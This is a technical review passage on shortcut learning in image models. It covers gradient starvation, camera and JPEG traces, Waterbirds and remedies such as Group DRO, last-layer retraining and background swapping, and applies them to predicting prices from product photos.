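In another experiment, a simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple one. Shah and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even when the test data resemble the training data. This result is stronger than the combined model's failure in the hypothetical market, where the shortcut improved the test score until sellers changed their photos.

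*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photo task and finds networks that use the photo half. It does this by representing a network's features with the most important components of its weights. The original failure therefore came from the training procedure, not from a limit on what the networks could represent.

Gradient starvation is one explanation of how a network can completely ignore a useful feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for predicting categories.

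In a classifier with two classes, each example changes the weights by an amount proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the network's score in favour of the correct class. At the start, m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. If the background alone raises m to 5, the factor falls to 0.007. The example then has about 75 times less influence on training, including on what the network learns about the item. Examples where the background is misleading still have a large influence, so starvation is most severe when there are few of them.

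Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in a kernel model with two linked features, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They also trained a small network to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When a slight shift left a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal direction, and longer training didn't change this.

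The theorem doesn't cover price models trained with squared error, where a training example's influence is proportional to its remaining error. But the ten-pixel example with perfect agreement shows a similar effect. Both cues reduce the same error, and the item's weight stops at 0.1 once that error is gone. If the background leaves part of the price unexplained, the model keeps learning to use the item from the remaining error.

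Switching to squared error doesn't solve the problem either. Pezeshki and colleagues propose a penalty on large outputs to reduce gradient starvation. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty becomes very strong, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy weights its features in the same proportions as one trained with squared error. In their clustered data, both classifiers still give more weight to the shortcut.

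### A proof that the shortcut suppresses the real signal

Real networks develop new features as they train, but kernel theories treat a network's features as nearly fixed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) accounts for this development by analysing a network with one hidden ReLU layer as both of its layers train on batches of new examples.

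Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, a rule known as XOR, so neither number predicts the label alone. Similarly, an unusual colour might raise the price of one brand's bags and lower the price of another's, so a model would have to consider brand and colour together. The third number is the shortcut, which the network can read directly and which matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples.

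Early in training, the parts of the weights that detect the shortcut and the real signal both tend to grow by a constant factor at each step. But the shortcut part gets a head start of a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, or about 100 for 10,000 inputs. The network soon predicts almost entirely from the shortcut. Its predictions become confident on the many examples where the shortcut is right, so those examples influence training less, and the part that detects the real signal almost stops growing. This resembles gradient starvation, in a network that learns its own features.

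The proof shows that accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on those where it doesn't, even though the network has had enough examples to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut had been absent. However, the proof requires the share of misleading examples to shrink towards zero as d increases. In most markets for second-hand goods, plenty of cheap items presumably appear on good backgrounds, so this condition may not hold.

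A larger, fixed share of misleading examples can improve the outcome. In simulations with 100 inputs, some groups of units in the network learned the real signal later in training, while separate groups kept the shortcut.

A simplified calculation for a single unit indicates how long this might take. After the shortcut's influence has settled, the real signal grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

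This is about 0.40 if 10% of examples are misleading, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.01 if 0.1% are. A network would therefore take more than four times as long to learn the real signal with 1% misleading examples as with 10%. Even 10% isn't always enough, since the real signal remained suppressed throughout one simulated run with that share.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, seem to contradict this proof. They treat training examples as players in a game, where each example strengthens either a part of the network that detects the shortcut or a part that detects the core feature. In their theory, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut in the long run, while training on small random batches, which adds noise to each step, favours the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also train on batches, but find that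 training favours the shortcut.

Both results can be right because their assumptions differ. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result requires very large batches, which average out most of the noise. Li and colleagues assume that the network has already developed separate parts for the two features, and that the core feature is always correct. In their experiments with coloured digits, the networks learned colour first and shape later, which agrees with the other work on the order of learning. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. However, Hermann and colleagues found a clear bias with batches of 64, so small batches do not guarantee that a network will avoid it.

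### When networks abandon a shortcut

Several of these results suggest that a network can move from the shortcut to the core feature as training continues. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the amount of data determines when this happens. They compare learning to compressing a dataset into the shortest possible message. The message contains a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections for the rule's mistakes. A complex rule takes longer to describe but needs fewer corrections.

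Suppose a shortcut predicts the price band 90% of the time and a complex rule based on the item predicts it 99% of the time. For two equally common bands, the corrections take about 0.47 bits per photo with the shortcut and 0.08 with the complex rule. If the complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, its total message (the rule plus the corrections) is shorter only with more than about 26,000 photos. If the shortcut were also right 99% of the time, the complex rule's message would always be longer.

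Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. Their theory is consistent with the XOR results, which showed that a shortcut with few exceptions is hard to displace. It may also fit the Cambridge house study, where doubling the training set barely changed which cues the building-age classifier used. The larger set had only 3,900 photos, which might have been too few to make the classifier switch.

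Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that the timing depends on *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In their theory, a network that relies on a shortcut has larger weights than one that relies on real features. Weight decay slowly moves it from one to the other, which takes a time proportional to

(1 / ηλ) × log(V_shortcut / V_real)

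where η is the learning rate, λ is now the strength of the weight decay, and each V is the sum of squared weights for that kind of solution. With too little weight decay, the network keeps the shortcut for the whole of training. With too much, it fails to learn either.

Weight decay works much like the penalty in the ten-pixel example, but that penalty made the model rely more on the background. The difference depends on which solution has the smaller weights. A prominent background needs only a small weight, so the penalty favours it. Truong and Truong argue that shortcuts need large weights because they depend on only a few channels. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they explain why the network finds the shortcut first by assuming that it has the smaller weights.

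Experiments with coloured borders don't settle whether moderate weight decay helps networks abandon a shortcut. Networks were trained on photos of ten kinds of object, with borders whose colour matched the object 95% of the time, then tested on photos without borders. In a small network, accuracy was 58% to 69% with weak decay, 55% to 58% with moderate decay and 26% to 44% with strong decay. These results don't support the claim that moderate decay helps. ResNet-18 did best with moderate decay, at 78% compared with 74% for weaker and 75% for stronger settings, but these figures seem to come from one run each.

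The method failed on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is a real background. The small network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was between 7% and 9% at every setting. Truong and Truong suggest that the network encodes scenery at every level, from colour to the overall scene, so weight decay can't shrink the scenery features separately from the bird features. If they are right, increasing weight decay is unlikely to help a price model ignore a messy kitchen.

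### What applies to prices

None of these studies trains a network to predict prices from photos. They also use different kinds of targets and error measures, which affects how well their results might carry over.

| Work | Target | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* | Any number | Squared error |
| Hermann and colleagues | Two classes | Squared error |
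| Lim and colleagues, main theory | Two classes | Squared error |
| Li and colleagues | Two classes | Squared error |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Two classes | Cross-entropy |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Two classes | Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy |

Only the first result covers regression in the full sense, and its proofs concern linear models and networks with a fixed random first layer. The other results based on squared error apply most directly to a market with two prices. The XOR proof and the theory of gradient starvation apply more closely to models that predict price bands, such as the classifiers in *AI Blue Book*, because developers usually train such models with cross-entropy.

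A model that sorts photos into price bands may learn little more from a photo once it can confidently predict the right band from the background. A model that predicts an exact price still has an error to reduce if it predicts $190 from the background and the item costs $200. It might therefore learn more about the item than the classifier would from the same photos, though it could also reduce the error by learning finer details of the background.

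## Camera and file traces that remain when the background is gone

Cutting an item out of its photo removes the background, but the item's pixels still carry traces of the camera and software that produced them. If these traces correlate with price, a model trained on cut-outs could use them.

*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) contains the clearest example with product photos. The researchers trained networks to tell which of two manufacturers had made a shampoo bottle, using 3,090 close-ups of the undersides of bottles, cropped tightly around the printed batch code. The only clue was a subtle difference in the printing. Four people took the photos in one room under controlled lighting, using five phones equally often for each manufacturer.

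A ResNet-34 network trained on photos from all five phones classified 97.4% of the test photos correctly. The researchers then trained it on iPhone and Samsung photos of only the first manufacturer's bottles, and Huawei and Redmi photos of only the second manufacturer's. Accuracy on the same test photos fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The network assigned every iPhone and Samsung photo to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi photo to the second, so it was evidently recognising the phone. A network trained on photos of both manufacturers' bottles from just the iPhone and the Samsung scored 95.7%, so a lack of variety in the training photos doesn't explain the failure.

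### How cameras and files leave traces

A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint coloured fringes around objects. A sensor's pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity to light. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, so the camera's software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, then reduces noise and sharpens the result. Apps and websites often resize the photo, which blends neighbouring pixels according to a formula. JPEG compression then divides the photo into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rounds off fine detail in each one.

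Many photo files also include a record of the camera and its settings, called Exif data. Deleting this record doesn't remove the traces, because they are in the pixels.

Doersch, Gupta and Efros described an early case in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015). They trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches of a photo, hoping it would learn about objects. For some photos, the network instead used colour fringes to infer each patch's position relative to the lens.

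People rarely notice these traces because they are faint, and JPEG is designed to discard detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. But a network can combine weak evidence from thousands of pixels. Suppose a camera's software makes alternate pixels lighter and darker by half a brightness level, on a scale from 0 to 255, while the rest of the photo varies randomly from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of five levels. At any one pixel, the pattern is a tenth as large as the random variation. Averaging over a photo of 224 by 224 pixels shrinks the random variation to 5/224, or about 0.02 levels, so the pattern is 22 times as large as the variation that remains. In a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, it is still about three times as large.

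A small patch of a photo can be enough to identify the camera. In *First Steps Toward Camera Model Identification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bondi, Baroffio and colleagues (2016) distinguished between 18 camera models using patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Jackson and colleagues' networks used patches of 32 by 32 pixels and, 67% to 95% of the time, identified the right phone out of five.

Jackson and colleagues also tried to find out which traces the networks were using. Randomising the colours in training barely affected ResNet-34's ability to recognise which phone had taken a photo. The network was also 99.2% accurate when trained on the left halves of the photos and tested on the right halves. The sensor's pattern differs between the halves, so it is an unlikely explanation. They concluded that the phones' image-processing software was the most likely source, though they couldn't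 confirm this without knowing how the software worked. Shrinking the photos to 224 by 224 pixels didn't solve the problem, since two older networks that required this still recognised the phone at least 94% of the time.

### What image encoders retain

Several price models, including the Cambridge house classifier, rely on an existing *encoder*, a network that converts a photo into features. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders by training a linear classifier to recover camera and processing details from their features. The linear classifier did best with contrastive vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching photos to captions. With some of these, it was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of six JPEG settings the researchers had used.

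Success at identifying the camera is harder to interpret, because people photograph different things with different cameras, so the subject of a photo can give clues to its camera. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each photo, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. With nine camera manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time, but predictions based on any of the contrastive vision-language encoders were right more than 20% of the time, and for some encoders more than 30%.

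They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photo, an encoder had to find the photo of the same subject taken with the other type of camera. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the wrong options also came from that other type, but their accuracy fell below 85% when the wrong options came from the same type as the given photo. Encoders could rate photos of two different subjects as more similar than two photos of the same subject because the first pair shared a camera type.

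*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) investigates why encoders retain these traces. The table shows some of its results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, along with two remedies the paper tested.

| Measurement | Guessing | Ordinary training | Extra augmentation | Correction layer | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting recovered | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
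| Amount of resizing recovered | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera manufacturer recovered | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Object recognised | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Effect of JPEG setting, in points | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of resizing, in points | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Effect of camera type, in points | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

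To measure the effect of JPEG settings, the researchers classified each test photo by finding the most similar example photos. In one version, examples of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test photo and all other examples had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two. They measured the effect of resizing the same way, and used the paired photos for camera type.

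These effects were small, even though the researchers arranged the examples to make the traces as helpful or misleading as possible. They were larger for contrastive vision-language encoders. ImageNet's labels are only weakly related to file settings, so the traces might affect a model more if it were trained on data where they are closely related to price.

### Why some encoders retain more

Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders learn to use the traces because the traces correlate with what the training photos show. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, photos with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land.

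To measure such correlations, they used Cramér's V,

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

where χ² measures how far the observed combinations of class and setting depart from what independence would produce, n is the number of photos and k is the number of classes or settings, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. For JPEG settings, it was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with many more classes. Encoders trained on the larger version retained more traces.

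Part of each V is probably due to chance, because classes with few photos will have slightly uneven settings even if settings are unrelated to class. By the usual formula, chance alone would give about 0.028 for the standard version and 0.039 for the larger one. Removing it leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, so the larger version still has the stronger correlation. But the datasets also differ in size and in how finely they divide objects into classes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

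Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They re-saved every photo, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and trained a new network for each value of p. When p was zero, a classifier could recover the JPEG settings about as well as by guessing. As p increased, the classifier did better and the settings influenced object recognition more. Strong correlations between setting and class reduced accuracy on ordinary test photos but raised it on test photos with the same correlation, much as white backgrounds did in the hypothetical market.

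The amount of resizing and the camera manufacturer also became easier to recover from the networks, although the researchers had manipulated only the JPEG settings. The networks seem to have learned to use faint pixel patterns in general. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the processing details were easiest to recover after the third of five blocks of layers and harder after that. With strong correlations, they became steadily easier to recover through the last block.

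A similar effect appeared with camera settings in LAION. Across networks trained on three sets of 6.4 million photos, stronger correlations between camera settings and caption topics made the camera type more disruptive. The networks' ability to recover camera details changed less consistently.

Ramos and colleagues had proposed another explanation, *augmentation*, which means randomly altering photos during training. Encoders such as DINOv2, which learn without labels or captions, retain fewer traces, and their training includes heavy changes to colour and sharpness. When Ramos and colleagues added similar changes to the training of a CLIP-style encoder, it retained much less information about processing. The two explanations are compatible, since augmentation makes a trace less reliable even if it correlates with content. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because some versions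 of SigLIP, another contrastive encoder, retain relatively little JPEG information even when trained without it.

The first remedy in the table adds random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion during training. The second adds a linear layer to a finished encoder. Training then alternates between teaching a classifier to recover the JPEG settings from the layer's output and changing the layer so that the classifier fails but the features stay close to the originals. Although this training used only JPEG settings, it also made the camera manufacturer harder to recover.

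Each remedy reduced object recognition accuracy by about one percentage point. A price model could lose more accuracy, because greyscale hides the colour of a gold chain and blurring hides the stitching on a bag.

### When re-saving photos moves the cue

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, found that a network trained on marketplace photos used file format as a shortcut. They trained it to distinguish 169,751 real product-review photos in WebP format from 16,776 AI-generated JPEGs. On products that weren't in the training data, the network scored 0.9999 on a measure for which 1 is perfect and random ranking would give about 0.09. Its score fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the generated test photos to WebP.

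The researchers then retrained the network with the generated photos converted to WebP. It scored 0.9976 on test photos converted in the same way, but caught only 24.7% of generated photos in their original files. The real photos had not gone through this conversion, so the network could use signs of it to recognise the generated ones.

Giving both groups the same final conversion worked much better, raising the score on original files by 0.176 on average. Even then, 44 simple measurements of pixel patterns scored 0.7145 at separating the groups, compared with 0.254 for random ranking. Some of that separation may reflect real evidence of AI generation, but an identical last step doesn't necessarily erase earlier differences between the files. Re-saving every cut-out in one format would therefore be a sensible precaution for a price model, but it wouldn't guarantee that all such traces were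 removed.

### What this could mean for prices

No study appears to have tested whether a price model uses camera or file traces, but it is reasonable to infer that one could. If professional sellers use different cameras or editing software from casual sellers and also sell more expensive goods, a photo with its background removed still contains a cue to the type of seller. The car images in *DVM-CAR*, for instance, might contain traces of a dealer's camera even after the forecourt is removed.

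There is good evidence that product photos can identify sellers. In *You Are Your Photographs*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise vendors on three illegal online markets from their photos, after removing the Exif data. They divided each vendor's photos into two random halves, and the best network matched the halves with at least 97.5% accuracy. But they designed their system around visible features such as background and camera angle, because earlier work had found these more useful than camera noise for identifying photographers. Cutting out the item would remove many of these features and probably leave a much weaker cue.

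Even a weak camera cue could help a model predict prices. Suppose sellers in the hypothetical market use a professional camera for 90% of the $200 items and 10% of the $100 items, and a network can identify the type of camera from a cut-out 80% of the time. The predicted camera type would then indicate the correct price for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items. A model that used only this cue would predict $174 or $126, with an R² of 0.23, compared with 0.64 for white backgrounds.

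### How to test a price model

The simplest test is to save all the test photos the same way and see whether the errors increase. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, did this with networks that estimate how far a photo has been rotated. Rotating a JPEG also rotates its grid of compression blocks, which reveals the angle. Saving the rotated photos again at high quality raised one network's average error from 2.84° to 24.45°.

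The networks that relied heavily on the grid predicted one of 360 one-degree bins, while those that output continuous values mostly didn't use it. Woehrer suggests that narrow bins reward any cue that makes an estimate slightly more precise. Models that predict price bands aren't necessarily more vulnerable than those that predict exact prices, because five broad bands wouldn't reward such precision.

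If a price model's error rises sharply after a mild re-save, that would suggest the model relies on file traces. If the error stays the same, that is some evidence against reliance, but earlier traces may have survived. The developer should also save each cut-out twice, once with settings typical of professional sellers and once with settings typical of casual sellers, and calculate the swap ratio. A ratio consistently above 1 would be evidence of reliance, and a ratio close to 1 for nearly every item would be evidence against it.

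Heavier compression can also lower a predicted price legitimately, by hiding the quality of the material. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) dealt with a similar problem in a detector of AI-generated images that was trained on compressed real photos and uncompressed generated ones. Compressing generated images made the detector more likely to call them real, but compression might have destroyed signs of generation. So the researchers compressed real photos, which had no such signs to destroy. The share correctly called real rose from 80% to 95% with light compression and to 100% with heavy compression, so the detector was responding to the compression itself. An equivalent test for prices would need a market where expensive items have the more heavily compressed photos. If compressing a photo there raises the predicted price, lost detail is an unlikely explanation.

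To test for camera traces, the developer could photograph 100 items with several phones and professional cameras, keeping the light, angle and backdrop the same, then cut out the items and save them identically. Taking two shots of each item with each camera would show how much predictions vary when the camera stays the same. If they typically vary by about 10%, 100 items would be enough to detect a swap ratio of about 1.03, meaning that predicted prices are about 3% higher with one camera than with another. A ratio clearly above that between repeat shots would show that the camera affects the predicted price, but the cause might be a sharper lens revealing better stitching rather than a camera trace.

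A photo of a plain grey card avoids this last problem because it shows no item. Woehrer ran a similar test with random textures, which don't show which way is up. When the textures had been heavily JPEG-compressed before rotation, one network's estimates matched the angle of the JPEG grid to within 5° in 96% of cases, against 11% expected by chance. If a price model consistently gives higher prices to grey cards photographed with professional cameras under the same light, it is responding to the camera. Equal prices are only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the camera when pricing items, because it may treat photos with no item differently.

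## Training on swapped backgrounds and other ways to reduce the reliance

A developer who finds that a price model relies on the background can try to remove the reliance by training the model differently. Researchers have developed several ways to do this for image classifiers and often compare these methods on Waterbirds, the collection of bird photos pasted onto scenes of land or water.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

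Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds. A classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a duck, or a landbird. The 4,795 training photos fall into four groups:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these photos. Researchers call the two groups where it doesn't match the *minority groups*. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly on these groups, but its average accuracy will barely drop. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the photos, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still be right on 98.8% of photos in a set with the same mix.

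*Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and background the classifier handles worst, avoids this problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard network on Waterbirds and got an average accuracy of 98.1% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

For prices, the groups could be combinations of price band and background type, and the measure could be pricing error instead of accuracy. In the hypothetical market, the model that combines appearance and background has an overall error of $27, but its error is about $76 both for $100 items on white and for $200 items on other backgrounds.

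### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is the error measure used in training. *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, their algorithm takes a training photo from some group g and does the following:

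1. It multiplies group g's weight by e^(η × loss), where the loss is the network's loss on that photo and η is a small constant.
2. It rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the photo, by an amount proportional to group g's weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the network learns more from their photos. If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 updates for each group.

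In the hypothetical market, minimising the worst group's squared error produces the appearance-only model. Its error is $40 in all four groups, and no model given only these two cues can have a smaller error in its worst group.

A large network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group then has almost no training loss, so weighting the groups differently has little effect. With standard settings, Group DRO got every training photo right, but its worst-group accuracy on test photos was 76.9%. A strong penalty on large network weights prevented perfect memorisation and raised that accuracy to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. This resembles the ten-pixel example, where a penalty kept the background in use.

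Models also tend to do worse on new photos from small groups than on the training photos from those groups. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of photos in the group and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

After a wider search for good settings, Group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Showing the network all four groups equally often reached 88.0%, so most of the gain did not require adjusting the weights during training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% with Group DRO and to 95.1% with equal sampling.

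### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network that relies on scenery has failed to learn what the birds look like. They trained a network on photos in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photos but about 94% on birds against plain grey. So the network could recognise the birds, but it gave the scenery too much weight when both were present.

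They also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds photo was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a price model's predicted log price were likewise the sum of a part for the item and a part for the background, a given change of background would multiply every item's predicted price by about the same factor.

Their remedy, *deep feature reweighting* or DFR, changes only how the network weighs its features:

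1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set of photos with equal numbers from each group, preferably photos the network hasn't seen.
3. Discard the last layer, leave the others unchanged, and train a new last layer on the balanced set.

For Waterbirds, they trained the new layer on about 500 photos, with a penalty that pushes it to use only some of the network's 2,048 features. They did this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. When the balanced set came from photos the network had already trained on, worst-group accuracy was 90.2%.

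For a model that predicts an exact price, the new last layer would usually be a linear regression, which takes little compute to fit. However, the method can only use features the earlier layers already extract. The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet, and a new last layer on top of the ImageNet features alone reached 88.7%. Much of the network's ability to recognize birds may therefore have come from ImageNet. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%.

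A similar limit appeared with pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Retraining the last layer was enough to recognise the vehicles well when the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training pictures, but not when it always matched. A price model may likewise need features that models don't learn from ImageNet, such as those that distinguish a real designer bag from a copy.

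### Making the missing photos

Group DRO and DFR both need photos in which the background and the label disagree, and someone has to identify them. Automated Background Swapping creates such photos from ordinary ones. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe these steps:

1. A person divides a few hundred photos into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and marks those that contain the bird. A small network learns from these examples to find the bird in every training photo.
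2. The software cuts out each bird, and an image-filling network completes the scenery behind it.
3. During training, the software randomly rotates, resizes and moves each bird, then pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The label still describes the bird.

Marking 287 Waterbirds photos took one person a little over four hours. Nobody has to label the backgrounds as land or water, because the software picks one of the two bird classes with equal probability and then uses a background from a photo of that class.

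Xiao and colleagues had already trained a network on random-class backgrounds, and its background gap disappeared. Roder and Schweighofer contribute a way to mix backgrounds automatically with a small amount of labelling, and they test it when the original photos contain no mismatches. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | With minority groups | Without minority groups |
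|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary, with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated Background Swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Chang and colleagues' earlier method also alters the photos, but it needs a mask for every one of them.

Group DRO and DFR fail in the last column because no choice of weights can make up for missing photos. If every training landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, a classifier that recognises only scenery can get every photo right. Reweighting changes the weights wᵢ in

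Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

but this classifier's losses are all close to zero, so it does well whatever the weights are. DFR has the same difficulty, because the scenery is still a perfect guide in the photos available for retraining the last layer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a few mismatched photos can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. They first trained a network to classify birds without any photos of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data that included both groups raised this to 89.9%, although only 56 photos of waterbirds on land and 184 of landbirds on water were available.

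The advantage of swapping is less certain when the training data contain minority groups. In Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 comparison, swapping reached 93.0% and beat DFR by 2.3 points, but Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 92.9% for DFR. Sagawa and colleagues had also reported 91.4% for Group DRO, higher than the 82.2% in the 2026 comparison. The results probably differ partly because Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy to decide when to stop training, while the earlier studies used worst-group accuracy to choose their settings.

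### What affects the result

Heavy augmentation mixed photos together, pasted rectangles from one photo into another and changed the colours. This may have increased the network's reliance on backgrounds, because a pasted rectangle of lake brings part of the label "waterbird" with it, which rewards the network for recognising water. Random changes to photos therefore aren't enough unless they break the link between the background and the label.

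The quality of the masks matters more than the quality of the filled-in scenery. Filling the hole left by the bird with the photo's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Masks that included too much background also did little harm, but masks that missed parts of the bird reduced accuracy sharply, probably because pieces of the original bird remained in the scenery. Roder and Schweighofer use a strict mask to cut out the bird and a more generous one to remove it from the background.

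They also built a test with vehicles, which is closer to pricing. An image generator produced sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Each type appeared in two settings in training and in the other two in testing. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and neither DFR nor Group DRO did better. Swapping backgrounds reached 87.2%, or 90.1% with more exact masks. Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5%.

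Swapping backgrounds isn't always worthwhile. In the easiest version of a test with four dog breeds, training on swapped backgrounds scored 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. Some minority photos in that version had the same background for all four breeds, so a model could already learn from ordinary training that the background can be misleading.

Large pretrained models don't reliably avoid the problem either. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background and did much worse without that instruction. Some of these errors may come from mistakes about which species count as waterbirds. CLIP did much better on the dog photos, where it beat training on swapped backgrounds in three of six versions.

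### Finding and correcting shortcuts with very little data

A real dataset may contain only a handful of mismatched photos, and the developer may not know which ones they are. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for detecting and correcting shortcuts under these conditions. They tested the methods on nine dataset versions, which used artificial squares, photos of faces, and microscope images of tissue and ovarian follicles. Except for the follicles, each version had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group.

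Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, was tested as a way to detect shortcuts. It makes an attribution map for every image and arranges the maps by similarity, so that a person can look for clusters that suggest a shortcut. SpRAy was reliable only for the images of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In one set of face images, where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that really had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there.

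In another dataset, where gender was the shortcut for predicting hair colour, SpRAy produced no usable groups and often sorted the photos by background colour instead. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. A developer with only a vague suspicion would find this harder.

They then tested five corrections: DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction. In CFKD, an image generator alters each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who could be a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training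 set with its original label.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones. The results for the squares are from the version in which brightness matched the class 98% of the time.

| Correction | Squares | Follicles | Average of all nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
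| Group DRO | 61.3% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

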